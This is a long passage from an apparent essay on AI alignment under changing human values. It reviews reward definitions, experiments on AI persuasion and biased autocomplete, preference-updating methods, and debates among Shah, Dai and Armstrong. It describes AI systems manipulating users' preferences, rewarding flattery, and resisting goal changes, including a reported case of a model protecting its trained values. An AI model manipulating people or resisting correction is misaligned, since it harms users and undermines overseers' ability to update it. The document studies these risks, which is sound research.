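|---|---|---|
| Left alone, she gets a | 1 | 0 |
| Influenced, she gets b | 0 | 3 |

Leaving her alone is better by her present values, 1 to 0. Influencing her is better by the values she holds when she gets the option, because she would score b at 3 after the change but a at only 1 without it. Requiring both sets of values to approve favours neither choice, since her present values rank a first and her altered values rank b first.

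This AI already knows everything the user wants and would come to want, so more data would not help it choose. Judging by the values of the moment also involves comparing a 3 from one frame of mind with a 1 from another. Dividing all the altered scores by four would lower b's score to 0.75, and the AI would leave her alone, even though both sets of values would still rank the options as before. Her choices can't show which scale is right, because in either frame of mind they reveal only how she compares the options with each other.

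The numbers also don't show whether the influence would be good for her. If b is life in a cult, most people would want the AI to leave her alone. If b is playing the violin, and she dislikes the idea only because she has never tried it, they might want the AI to encourage her. Similarly, when Carroll and colleagues kept the mathematics of one of their examples but changed the story, the influence could seem desirable.

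### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI should maximize when people's values can change. The table applies each rule to the example above, assuming that influencing the user carries no penalty in itself.

| Rule | Whose scores count | Choice in the example | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence her | Rewards making people easier to please |
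| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence her | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave her alone | Can hold people to values they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Leave her alone | Rules out helping her improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her values develop | Leave her alone | Often permits little except inaction |
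| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Either | Limits what the AI can do, and still rewards influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could reach | Leave her alone | May permit only inaction |

Real-time reward can encourage a system to change people's preferences, even though it scores each action by what they want at the time. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, and each one he sees after that scores +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that learn from clicks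 come close to using real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Stopping the system from planning ahead prevents it from influencing users slowly over time, but it also makes the system ignore the later harm from quicker influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

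Using the person's initial values as a fixed target also has problems. A therapy chatbot that had learned what its user endorsed in the first week might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. This rule can even require an AI to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score every step at −10.

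Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it. Anything that wins a rater over by the end, including flattery or leaving out awkward facts, can then earn a reward.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, lets the AI influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no AI under every set of values she could come to hold. Among the behaviors that pass this test, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one set of values without becoming worse under another. Doing nothing always passes, because it is the same as having no AI. Since an AI has to do something, ParetoUD leaves things as they are when neither option is preferred under every set of values. That is why it leaves the user in the example alone, even though she would have preferred b under her altered values.

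The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they can't show how often. The model also can't directly represent what someone thinks about a change itself, such as whether she is happy to have her mind changed by evidence but not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose values may change.

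### Influence that nobody chose

Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person if the person's values develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. They say the AI has an incentive to influence the person only if every best-scoring way of behaving involves such influence. By these definitions, an AI can change people's values without having an incentive to.

The owners of a fitness app might instruct it to talk users into buying the premium plan, which would be intended influence. They might instead train it to maximize renewals. If users renewed more often when they felt anxious about their weight, the app might learn to make them anxious, even though nobody chose that. Or the app might display calories simply to be accurate, and some users might start to judge every meal by its calorie count. That would be a side effect if the owners would have earned just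 as much without that change.

The owners could stop the sales talk by changing an instruction. They would have to change what they reward to stop the app from making users anxious, because if they only banned certain messages, the app might learn another way to get the same renewals during training. The change in how people see food might continue no matter what the owners reward, and they would have to notice it before they could address it.

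### How far a conversation can move people

The best recent evidence on persuasion concerns AI systems told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

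In the first two experiments, the AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points on average, compared with 4.7 for members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, did worse than the AI systems even though they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person.

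Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. How much people suspected a persuader of lying was almost unrelated to how inaccurate the persuader's claims were (a correlation of 0.05).

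The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

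An assistant that recorded people's opinions on the day of the conversation would have captured a shift that later faded by about 85%. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most Americans' answers vary around a settled view. But people may have no settled view to return to on a question like copied minds. The participants also had few such conversations. The effect might never have time to fade in someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every week, though Hackenburg and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

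### When the assistant finishes the sentence

People may also change their minds when they have asked only for help with writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested ways to continue their sentences, which the researchers had biased towards one side. In a survey after the task, the participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

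Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports the shift as roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, similar to the immediate effect of the AI systems that openly argued for a policy, although the scales and comparison groups differ. Participants' views shifted even if they didn't accept the suggested text, and warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference. A survey that follows the task can't show whether the new attitudes last.

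*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation of why people don't notice AI's influence, based on interviews with 19 writers and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work and took attention away from thinking up ideas. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment considering it instead of looking for her own idea.

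*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that found the same pattern. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

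AI-assisted writing can mislead a system that learns from text, even if the writer's opinion never changes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies how AI use changes readers' impressions of writers and their views. A model trained on people's writing is in much the same position as those readers. If a woman who mildly supports the death penalty accepts a forceful sentence suggested by an AI because it saves time, the model may later learn from that sentence as a sample of human opinion.

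### When people hear their own views back

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that such loops could narrow the opinions of a whole population. In its mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements of it. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells them the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on again.

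Let λ₁ be how much weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the AI's. One unit of confidence that leaves the AI comes back, after a round trip through everyone, as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units. If this is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and people find the true number. If it is above 1, the echoes grow, and people become certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and one AI, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust an AI less if it speaks for a larger crowd, and that fact-checking would pull the other way.

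The model assumes there is a true number and people keep measuring it. That assumption suits a question about the effects of a tax better than one about whether copied minds should vote. If people's values don't yet answer a question, people have no measurements to correct the echo, and they might settle on whichever answer happened to be popular early on.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, and an "authority" that summarized the agents' views and shared the summary with them. Over 200 rounds on each of four topics, the agents converged on views near one end of the range. Language models may adopt a summary more readily than people do, so the simulation mainly shows how the mechanism could work.

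They looked for the same effect in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the three dates when the site switched to a new version, because other causes usually act more gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time.

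This is suggestive but weak evidence for a loop. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active individual users, all six of their measures pointed to lower variety after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant. They say they aren't certain why the drops happened. The measures also depend on which ideas people mention, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate may look similar. A narrower range of topics could mean that people had learned what the chatbot was good for.

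Laboratory experiments have shown people adopting an AI's errors more directly, though on questions not about values. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, so a second chance alone rarely led them to change an answer.

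### Changed opinions and changed values

Most of this evidence concerns opinions about particular issues, which can change while a person's values stay the same, as with the hosts who stopped offering cigarettes. Hackenburg and colleagues had told their AI systems to persuade people with information, and conversations with more factual claims tended to change opinions more. Many participants may have changed only their beliefs about a policy and still judged it by the same values.

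But if the information was false, a learner could record a preference that the person would drop as soon as she found that out. The dynamic-reward model does not distinguish these cases either, because a frame of mind θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

Researchers could look for a change in values by asking about other subjects. Suppose an AI argues against a tax on large inheritances. If it convinces a woman that the tax would raise little money, she should change her mind about the tax, but not about free school meals. If she has come to care less about inequality, her views on both may change. Researchers could also correct the claim about revenue and see whether she returns to her old opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people only about the proposals they had discussed, so their results can't show whether people's values changed or only their factual beliefs.

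Their follow-up suggests that a single conversation is unlikely to cause lasting changes in people's values. If the AI had made people care more about children in poverty, they would probably have given more of the second £1 too. But people usually acquire their values over years, so a fourteen-minute conversation is a poor test of what might happen to someone who grows up asking an AI for advice.

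### Attack and defence

In 2018, Wei Dai worried that helpful AI systems might corrupt people's values by accident, and also that people might use AI to manipulate others' values deliberately. If many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a reason to use them to change other people's values for the owner's benefit, even if everyone else loses more than the owner gains. Dai thought attackers would have the easier job because they can check whether the target has accepted a new value or started behaving as they want, and a machine can learn from that result. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference.

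Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments support part of this. They could measure success with three survey questions right after a conversation, and they withheld most of the transcripts partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train more persuasive models. Their participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, and the warnings in the autocomplete experiments didn't protect people.

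But they could measure only a change of opinion that quickly. An attacker who wants to change someone's values permanently would have to wait months to learn whether the attempt had worked, and in these experiments it mostly hadn't. The delay offers less protection against an attacker who needs only a vote or a payment this week.

There may also be defences that don't require distinguishing manipulation from information. Dai considered cutting off all outside contact, even with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them. He rejected this because it would also stop people learning from each other. Limiting AI systems to messages of human length and speed is a milder option, and it removed their advantage over the coached debaters. But it would also slow down useful explanations, and 100 slow chatbots could still talk to someone more often than one canvasser.

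In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano agreed that reasoning well about values is much harder than manipulating them. He thought new technologies and policies might reduce the pressures that distort people's reasoning, and said he and Dai disagreed mildly about which problems deserved the most work. Another participant expected an AI that shared its user's values to protect those values, since it would know the user didn't want them corrupted and would be better than the user at spotting the danger. Dai replied that other people might care less about this than he did, and that their AI systems would then care less too.

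One reader saw manipulation as one of many ways competing AI systems could do harm, an arms race being another, and thought it more important to avoid the competition itself. Dai suggested that AI systems might become very good at cooperating, or even merge. But he expected the terms of any merger to reflect how much power each side already had, and he thought manipulation would give an advantage to people with simple values and no doubts about them. Someone who wants only to glorify her god can tell her AI to block every message that might change her mind, but Dai could not, because he thought his values still needed to develop. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him.

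## Updating the AI as people change

A system that learned someone's values only once would slowly go out of date, even if nobody tried to manipulate that person. In 2018 Lucas Perry, host of the Future of Life Institute podcast, suggested to Shah that the machine could keep updating what it had learned. Shah thought this was broadly reasonable, but he worried that it patched a "fundamentally flawed paradigm", because it still assumed that people had a complete and timeless set of values to infer. He wanted AI systems to learn what people want in their present environment and not extrapolate to a future nobody has lived in. Once people had reached that future, adapted to it and worked out what they valued, the machine would learn those values from them.

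Such a machine would follow today's electoral law while nobody could be copied. Once copying became possible, it would wait for people to decide how to treat copied voters, then adopt their answer. Shah suggested two ways it could behave until then. It could be a helper in Christiano's sense, which keeps its user in effective control and asks whether her wishes have changed. Or it could follow norms, the rules that most people share and keep, such as not smashing a glass in a restaurant, even for fun. He hoped that a norm-following system could invent new technologies but let people decide whether to deploy them. He didn't know whether this would work, and existing norms would offer little guidance on copied voters, because people have none about them yet.

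Shah has kept to this general approach. A few years later, in an argument with Armstrong, he still wanted machines to ask people about unfamiliar choices. In December 2025, as head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he opposed binding safety commitments because the best thing to do keeps changing. Two or three years earlier, for instance, researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment, but the prevailing view was now that developers should filter it out. He again preferred to adapt rather than decide in advance, though he was discussing companies' plans and not people's values.

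### Asking again

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps an explicit memory of its user's preferences. It adds new ones, such as a preference for energy-efficient appliances, and revises old ones when her feedback contradicts them, for example when her favourite drink changes.

The timing of an assistant's questions may matter as much as their frequency. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF usually collects ratings as soon as people have read an answer, which rewards answers they like immediately. Someone who liked a confident piece of career advice may think less of it after six months in the job it led to.

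Raters' standards can also shift within a single session. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this by comparing only scores that a person gave within the same five seconds, so ten scores give 45 pairs. It treats differences smaller than 5% of the scale as no preference. This works when a rater gradually becomes stricter, but a rater who came to want something different would still leave contradictory comparisons in the data.

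Shah also suggested that an AI might keep a learned reward function only for a limited time. *HorizonBench* (2026) describes something similar in a test of whether assistants keep up with changing preferences. The test records the day a simulated user last expressed each preference, and by default the preference may come up again in conversation after 30 days. Using the same time limit for everything would lead an AI to ask many unnecessary questions, since most Americans' views on long-debated issues rarely change permanently. But a month might be too long for views about a technology that arrived last week.

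### Giving old answers less weight

Developers who can't ask everyone again may still have years of old comparisons. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization to use them. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization, multiplies each comparison's contribution to training by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present time step, t is the step when the rater made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, old and new comparisons count almost equally.

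Suppose the record covers 100 steps and γ is 0.95, a value that Son and colleagues used in several experiments. A comparison from the latest step has a weight of 1, one from step 51 about 0.08, and one from the first step about 0.006. If people's preferences changed at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect what they want now, but these carry about 65% of the total weight.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They simulated a sudden change of preferences by switching from one reward model's verdicts to another's at a certain step. When the change was large and recent, the weighted method ranked pairs of answers correctly as much as 20% more often than the unweighted one. In another test, preferences drifted from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, and the unweighted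 one about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well.

These results show that the weighting can work, but in every test the researchers had created the change themselves. The theory also requires developers to know roughly how much preferences have changed. It recommends

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where B is an upper limit on the total change and d is the number of features that describe an answer. With 8 features and 100 steps, γ should be 0.95 if B is 2, and 0.90 if B is 8. In one of their experiments, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change, which a real developer would seldom know. The exact value may not matter much, because in a simpler simulation the final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

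Changing preferences also make data less useful. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many comparisons if the total change in preferences stays the same, whereas standard methods need only 4 times as many when preferences never change. The finished model is also fixed, so next year's users will get a model that fits last year's preferences. Son and colleagues themselves compare this to the "initial reward" rule that Carroll and colleagues criticized.

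Age is a crude guide to which answers are out of date, because people rarely change their minds about everything at once. A user who used to want short replies and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be true. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) therefore presents a system that forgets selectively. It chooses which of several language models' replies to show a user, and keeps a confidence level for each kind of preference. When a user's rating differs from what the system predicted, it lowers its confidence in the preferences related to that reply and does not change the others.

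They tested the method with data from 1,500 people and 21 language models, again with simulated changes. When the changes were moderate, it scored 4.0 points higher than a system that always showed the reply it predicted the user would like best, and 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that never updated did worse than choosing replies at random.

Developers may want to keep some old answers even if people now disagree with them. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for training models continually, treats the weight given to new preferences as partly a decision about which values to preserve. If raters became more tolerant of cruelty after a year of ugly news, a rule that discounted answers by age would make the model more tolerant too. Retraining from scratch also has risks. *RAIE* (2026), on language models that recommend products,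 warns that it is very expensive and can disrupt correctly learned preferences that had not changed.

### How late an update can be

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy claim that their system detects a change after a single interaction, but they prove only that one interaction is enough to raise a running average of its errors to at least half their new size. The system still has to learn what the user wants instead. Among users whose preferences had flipped, it took up to 2,000 interactions to outperform the simpler system. A surprising rating can also be a slip, since people in the kidney experiments gave their less usual answer up to 20% of the time.

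Small changes in preference can take much longer to detect with reasonable confidence than large ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a woman used to choose A over B 80% of the time, and a learner has to determine whether she now chooses B 80% of the time. Each B multiplies the odds of a change by four, and each A divides them by four. To go from even odds to at least 100 to 1, the learner needs four more Bs than As, which takes about seven answers on average if she has changed. But if she has gone from choosing A 60% of the time to choosing B 60% of the time, each answer changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The learner then needs twelve more Bs than As, which takes about 60 answers on average, or five years at one question a month.

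A system that only shows people what it thinks they want may take even longer to adapt, because it gets no evidence about anything else. *PREFER* (2026) tests two ways of choosing which parts of product reviews to summarize for a simulated shopper whose interests change. Both lagged behind the change because they got feedback only after each summary, but the one that chose partly at random recovered better. Experimenting gives worse results when nothing has changed, though, and Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that no fixed amount of it works well both when preferences are stable and when they shift.

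Developers also need time to change the system once they know it is out of date. Shah told Wiblin that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the hardest part to change. A company produces one set of weights to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and improving one can affect the others unexpectedly. Filters outside the model are easier to change, and a stored list of one user's preferences presumably is too. But if a whole society changed its mind about copied minds, developers might well have to retrain the model. Shah also warned that small changes late in training can greatly alter how likely a model is to misbehave, so each update would need fresh testing.

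### When the AI has a reason to resist

The first problem Shah raised with Perry's suggestion was that the AI might not let people update it. Suppose a city has an AI manage its roads to make journeys as fast as possible, and the residents later decide they would rather have quiet streets. If the council changes the AI's goal, journeys will become slower, so the AI's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

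Shah thought it might help if the AI were uncertain about the right reward function. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to widen a road, and it assigns a 90% probability to residents wanting fast roads and 10% to their wanting quiet ones. The wider road is worth 10 if they want speed and −50 if they want quiet. Widening it without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the AI lets the residents decide, and they know what they want, they will stop the work if they want quiet, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. By the AI's own calculation, the result is better if people can stop it.

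This protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident. At 99.9%, letting the residents decide is worth only 0.05 more than going ahead, so even a small delay could outweigh it. Uncertainty also doesn't fully solve the problem if people really change, because an AI that is uncertain about what residents want today will still resist tomorrow's update once it has learned today's answer. An AI whose goal is to give them whatever they want at the time has no such reason to resist. But that rule, which Carroll and colleagues examined as "real-time reward", can reward an AI for making people easier to please. Shah later gave Dai the example of an AI that thinks it is allowed to inject someone with heroin because she will then want more. Letting people adapt and then learning what they want therefore works only if the AI doesn't steer how they adapt.

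Researchers have already seen a model try to protect its trained values from modification, in experiments by the AI company Anthropic that Wiblin mentions in his account of the 2025 interview. Shah said that the model was arguably doing what Anthropic had trained it to do, and that most such examples don't resemble a capable AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. That may be a good reason not to expect a catastrophe, but a model that protects its values would still hinder updates, even if those values were good last year.

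### Plans that can't be undone

Shah also worried that an AI might accept every update and still have started something that people couldn't stop. Suppose the AI that manages a city's roads plans as though residents' preferences will never change, and demolishes a neighbourhood for a motorway in March. If the residents come to prefer quiet streets in June, the AI can adopt the new goal immediately, but the houses will already be gone.

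*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests penalizing an AI for large effects on the world, and phasing the penalty out as the AI gathers evidence that it has the right goal. That makes sense if the goal is fixed. But if people change, even perfect evidence of what they want now is a poor guide to what they will want in thirty years, because longer-range forecasts are less accurate. The penalty would have to depend on how long an effect lasts, and some of it would have to remain no matter how much the AI learned.

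In December 2025 Shah expected models to learn to seek quick rewards, because companies were using reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. That tendency makes secret plans over many years less likely, but it protects less against permanent harm, since an AI could order the demolition in an afternoon.

### What counts as a small effect

Penalizing an AI for large effects requires a way to measure their size, and Armstrong argued that this measure has to come from human values. He was replying to people who hoped to build a safe and powerful AI first and add human values afterwards. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed testing whether such an AI could put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without wrecking the world.

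An AI that could do this would inevitably have other effects. Armstrong imagined it calculating that its work had slightly unbalanced the Earth, which would significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would move far less mass than the change in orbits, but nobody would want the AI to kill people to correct the orbits. Yet people hardly mind if an AI's actions change which couples meet, although this determines who is born. After finishing the strawberries, the AI would also have to decide who, if anyone, could use the machines it had built. Armstrong concluded that the AI would have to know what people value even in situations they had never faced, if only to avoid those situations.

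One reader doubted that people are indifferent to effects such as chaotic changes in the weather, arguing that they leave the weather to luck because they can't control it. An AI that used a fan to knock an apple off a table might know that the moving air would eventually steer a hurricane. Armstrong replied that people would mostly not mind if the weather stayed the same but came six days later. His reply relies on a judgement about which features of the weather matter to people, which supports his argument.

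Shah agreed that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values, but thought this had few implications. He argued that any very capable AI would know a lot about human values, and that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, possibly knew more about them than he did. He saw no reason why developers had to build in all of human values, including answers to exotic philosophical cases, when an AI could do what a well-meaning human assistant would do.

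### Whether the AI can just ask

Armstrong tested this with the case of an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah answered that the AI should describe the possibilities to its user, give her true and useful information about the consequences, and ask her to choose. If it can predict that her answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask her how she wants to be asked. If that doesn't settle it, the AI should choose at random or take an average, and if there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess. Shah expected most remaining cases to be rare or unimportant.

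These steps would work well for many decisions about the semi-sentient bears. Suppose a woman approves of making them after thinking about pets, but objects after thinking about servants. The AI could ask which comparison she wants to consider first, or whether she would like a week to consider both. She may not care, or her answer may also depend on how the AI words the question. If the decision is whether to sell the bears for another month, choosing at random does little harm, because she can change her mind. Choosing at random is much harder to accept for Armstrong's two AI designs, where the choice could shape everything that comes after.

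Another participant worried that an AI might word its questions to get answers that suited its goals. He suggested that its ordinary goals should have no control over the wording. The AI could only press a button that sends its supervisor a record of its internal workings, which people would then inspect. If no option seemed clearly acceptable, it would do nothing. Armstrong thought that even an AI that made tea would need so much information about acceptable trade-offs that developers might as well align it fully.

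Dai objected that a person's answer can be corrupted even if her own AI is honest. Suppose a friend sends her a new moral argument that bears on a decision she is about to make, but a hostile AI may have manipulated the friend. Shah thought the person's AI should explain the danger and let her decide whether to read the message. Dai replied that unless the AI can tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade, cautious people will end up cut off from everyone else's moral arguments and incautious people will end up manipulated. Shah suggested that the AI could point out persuasive arguments on the other side. Dai answered that these might be bad arguments too, so reading them wouldn't be safe either.

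Dai also asked what an AI should do if its user wants help becoming more faithful to a religion or a cause. Asking the user again later would be no use if she had made her values permanent by then. Shah thought the AI might warn the user and then help, since it wouldn't be hugely terrible if a few people did this. Dai expected the practice to spread, because people often gain status in a group by showing loyalty to its beliefs.

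Shah and Dai gave very different estimates of the danger. Shah put the risk that AI persuasion causes an existential catastrophe at roughly 1 in 1,000, about a hundredth of the risk from AI systems that aren't trying to do what people want. Dai thought the risk from such systems was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion. Shah called the figures he used "very fake", and said in advance that he would distrust them if they favoured working on persuasion. Both men's estimates are better read as a record of their beliefs than as evidence of how large the risks are.

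Shah added that laws and norms could handle some of these cases. Dai doubted that governments would act in time, since they hadn't stockpiled good respirators before COVID, which he thought would have been cheap. Shah later came closer to Dai's view, telling Wiblin that if AI research sped up dramatically, safety research would probably keep pace but governance might not.

Asking a person works when they have an answer or can form one, have enough time, and aren't under the influence of someone else's arguments. That probably includes most of what an assistant does in a day. The persuasion experiments suggest that asking twice could cover more cases. The AI could ask about an important decision, then wait several months and ask again before doing anything permanent, since most of the effect of a single conversation should have faded by then. This would help less with someone who hears the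 same arguments every week.

Armstrong's argument applies most strongly when the AI can't ask about everything. An AI that makes thousands of choices an hour has to know a good deal about its user's values just to tell which choices she would care about. Some decisions also can't wait for people to adapt, as doctors discovered when they treated the first ventilator patients. In those cases an AI would have to act on a guess about what people would decide with more time.

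## Predicting what people would come to value

An AI that can't wait for people to adapt could try to predict what they would decide. Proposals range from having a superintelligence model every living person to fitting trend lines to opinion polls.

| Method | Starts from | What it does | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A model of every person's mind | Works out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer | The wishes they would share | Their wishes diverge, or depend on how the machine extends them |
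| Value extrapolation | A goal learned from past examples | Finds several versions of the goal that fit those examples | A cautious choice, or a question to a person | No option is acceptable under every version |
| Amplification and debate | A person's judgement on small questions | Has AI helpers break up a hard question or argue about it | The verdict she might reach with far more time | She can't put what matters into words |
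| Statistical forecasting | Old surveys and texts | Extends past changes into the future | An estimate of later opinion | Opinion changes direction, or later opinion is worse |

### What Fred would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

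Sometimes giving a person a missing fact is not enough. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. A machine that could look inside Fred's mind might find that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if he hated less. In that case, Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should apply this reasoning to everyone. It would pursue what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. The machine would start from a readout or an approximate model of each person's brain, then do what he called "something complicated" to extend their wishes. He left that step to a generally intelligent AI and thought that trying to write it as an ordinary program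 was hopeless.

Yudkowsky was more specific about when the machine should treat its results as unreliable. "Spread" measures how unpredictable a person's extended wishes are. "Muddle" measures how far they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If there is too much spread and muddle, the machine should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

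The machine would also weigh how strong and clear people's wishes were, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky thought that if people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

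A machine could try to predict what people would come to value by simulating them living in many different environments and adapting to each. The result could depend on which environments the machine chose. A woman might want copied people to vote if she grew up with them as neighbours in the simulation, but not if she first heard of copying when a candidate made a million copies of his supporters. Shah's concession about value learning would apply here too. If experience changes values that much, more simulations would reveal more sets of values without showing which set is hers.

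Several later writers doubt that people's extended wishes would agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds it unhelpful to think of humanity as having a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. Yudkowsky's partial answer, quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, was that "coherent" means the AI should act only where people's extended wishes agree, and keep options open where they don't.

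That makes disagreement less dangerous, but it also limits what the method can do. If people would agree about preventing a plague but not about copied voters, the machine would work to prevent the plague and leave the electoral law alone, and officials would still have to decide who could vote.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, raises a different objection. The machine would deceive people if it concluded that wiser people would approve of a well-meant deception. The paper proposes minimum standards, including honesty and accuracy, that no prediction about people's wishes could override. Nobody can check what humanity would want after growing wiser, but developers can already check an AI's accuracy against the world.

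### Several goals that fit the same past

Armstrong's proposal needs much less than a model of everyone's brain. He and his co-author Rebecca Gorman use the term "concept extrapolation" to mean carrying a concept from one model of the world to another, and "value extrapolation" when the concept is a value or a goal. Concept extrapolation is meant to repair the damage from model splintering.

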